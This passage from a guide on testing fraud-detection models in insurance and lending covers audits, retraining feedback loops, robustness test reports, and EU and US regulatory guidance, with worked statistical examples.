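Audits also take up honest customers' time. The insurer can avoid delaying payment by auditing after it pays, but by then a garage may have repaired the car or the customer may have thrown away the broken television. A practical compromise is to choose the sample when claims arrive, ask the selected customers for extra photographs or original files at once, and finish the investigation after payment.

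### Why the rate changes

An audit measures manipulation during one period, but retraining the model can increase manipulation later. Suppose claimants discover that quoting a police reference number lowers their fraud score, and some begin to invent one. Their claims pass and the insurer records them as honest. When the insurer retrains the model on these records, a reference number lowers the score further, so more false claims pass. Training on labels from audited claims can interrupt this feedback loop if the audit sample contains enough of the false claims.

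Retraining can also hinder attackers because, as Lunghi and colleagues explain, a model that changes continuously is harder to study from outside. They add that researchers commonly assume an attacker can act before the model changes much. That assumption may hold for someone who can send thousands of queries in an hour, but it is doubtful for a thief with only a few cards.

Small audits detect only large changes. Suppose the insurer audits 1,000 claims each year and finds 6 manipulated claims one year and 12 the next. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four, so the insurer should not announce that fraud has doubled. It could spread the audit over the year to notice a sudden rise sooner, and repeat its robustness test whenever it retrains the model.

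### What to put in a test report

To judge a robustness score, a reader needs to know what the attacker could do and how hard the tester tried. The table shows a possible report for the insurer that caught 400 manipulated claims.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 7 of the motor claims model, with a threshold of 0.50 |
| Threat model | A lone claimant with one attempt; a repairer with 1,000 attempts a year |
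| Constraints | 9 of 40 fields mutable; computed fields recalculated; 99.8% of genuine claims passed the rule checker |
| Attacks and their strength | Random changes for the claimant; for the repairer, a search limited to 1,000 tries. Doubling the tries raised the success rate by one percentage point |
| Scores on fraudulent cases | The search flipped 120 of the 400 caught frauds (30%); a random change flipped 8 on average (2%) |
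| Estimated loss | £450,000 a year, with a range of £165,000 to £975,000 |
| Untested routes | Edited photographs, staged collisions, help from staff |
| Next test | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the insurer retrains the model, moves the threshold or changes the claim form |

The audit's loss estimate multiplies the 300 manipulated claims that the insurer probably accepted by an average overpayment of £1,500. The range reflects only the uncertainty about the number of claims. The true range is wider because the average overpayment is also rough, as it comes from six audited cases.

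The attack results instead show how much worse things could get. If everyone behind the 400 caught claims learned to alter them as well as the search did, another 120 would pass, costing the insurer about £180,000 more if they were of average size. The share of manipulated claims that the insurer catches would fall from 57% to 40% (280 out of 700). A report that gave only the 30% success rate would leave out both the added cost and the fall in the share caught.

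The report should list the routes that were not tested, because readers tend to assume that unmentioned routes are safe. A manager who sees a low success rate for attacks may not realise that nobody tested photographs. The report should also include failed attacks, with evidence that they were implemented correctly. The insurer should keep the full list of successful alterations in a separate document with restricted access, because a fraudster could use it.

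### European rules

None of the rules or guidance described here prescribes a perturbation budget, an attack or a pass mark for testing the robustness of claims and credit models.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the subject directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which the Act defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". They must also deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning in use, such as the one with the police reference numbers.

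The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the system's instructions. The same paragraph of the Act does not require a robustness score. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to help develop the missing standards and methods.

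Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That phrase fits a hacker better than a loan applicant, because the lender has invited the applicant to fill in the form. But the definition of adversarial examples covers an applicant who chooses false answers to mislead the model, so a cautious lender would include such applicants in the test.

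Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness, except where the system detects financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance pricing are not listed. In guidance on Annex III, the European Commission also places health insurance claims management outside the pricing category. The law firm William Fry says the Commission's draft guidelines apply the fraud exception only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. A lender could not rely on the exception merely because its credit model also catches some false applications.

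Article 15 therefore does not apply to many of the models that people have most reason to manipulate. In the Commission's examples, a system that flags possible fraud in applications for public sickness benefits is high-risk because it affects access to an essential public benefit, but a private health insurer's system for checking claims is not high-risk under the insurance category.

The Commission also gives the example of a tool that helps people complete a credit application and shows them how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. This tool falls outside the credit category if it plays no part in the assessment itself. It can help honest applicants, but it also lets dishonest ones try out false answers before applying. A lender that provides such a tool should let the simulated attacker use it.

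These interpretations could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the AI Omnibus, an amending law now in force, moved the start date for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

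EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) covers most other insurance models. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to set their own levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in proportion to the risk, and to make their systems resilient to adversarial attacks.

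The practical advice that follows is to keep IT infrastructure up to date and have fall-back plans. These measures help if an attack stops a system working, but not if a claimant enters a false date and the system works normally. A more useful annex suggests that insurers record how robust a model is to manipulation. For high-impact models, it also suggests recording the training data, settings and random seeds, which would let another team repeat a robustness test. EIOPA presents the annex's contents as illustrations rather than prescriptions.

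EIOPA also holds insurers responsible for models they buy. If a supplier will not reveal how a model works, an insurer can rely on contract terms, external audits and its own testing. A black-box attack suits the insurer's own testing because it does not require knowledge of the model's inner workings. From August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors apply it.

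### American guidance

State regulators supervise insurance in the United States and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which in December 2023 adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, the bulletin is meant to guide insurers in using AI consistently with existing laws, and is neither a model law nor a regulation.

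The NAIC has since developed a set of questions that examiners can ask insurers. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes its four parts, which cover topics including governance, high-risk systems and model data. Twelve states joined a pilot planned for March to September 2026. In August the NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* stresses that it is not a certification or a rating. A good test report would still give examiners useful evidence.

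In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced banking regulators' main guidance on models, a 2011 document known as SR 11-7. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

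The guidance recommends that people with enough expertise and independence challenge a model, and that banks compare its outputs with real outcomes. Its sections on testing and validation do not mention adversarial attacks. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. Missing labels distort the comparison with outcomes for fraud models, and random audits would make it more meaningful.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, such as a language model that reads loan documents. It also excludes simple rule-based software, such as the fixed checks that block some payments before a model scores them. A bank that tests only what the guidance defines as a model could therefore misjudge its risk.

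*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, the national bank regulator, adopted the new guidance and withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so further changes are possible.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives testers common names for attacks. Using them makes a threat model easier for an outside reader to follow, but a bank cannot use a taxonomy to determine how many successful attacks are acceptable.

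### Choosing a limit

Since there is no official limit on the attack success rate, a firm has to choose one and explain it. The limit should allow for chance variation between samples. In the example report, manipulation flipped the classifier's decision on 120 of 400 frauds, a success rate of 30% with a 95% interval of about 26% to 35%. If the insurer's limit were 30%, a slightly different sample could turn a pass into a fail.

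Comparing two versions of a model on the same frauds is more precise. Suppose 120 of the 400 frauds flip when the insurer tests version 7, and 150 flip with version 8. Of these, 50 flip only with version 8 and 20 only with version 7. If the versions were equally robust, those 70 differences would probably split more evenly, so version 8 is almost certainly weaker against this attack.

The insurer may still gain by using version 8. At £1,500 each, 30 more false claims would cost £45,000 a year, but only if everyone behind the 400 claims adapted as well as the search did. If version 8 also catches 100 frauds a year that version 7 missed, it would save £150,000 at the same average, which is more than the added loss.
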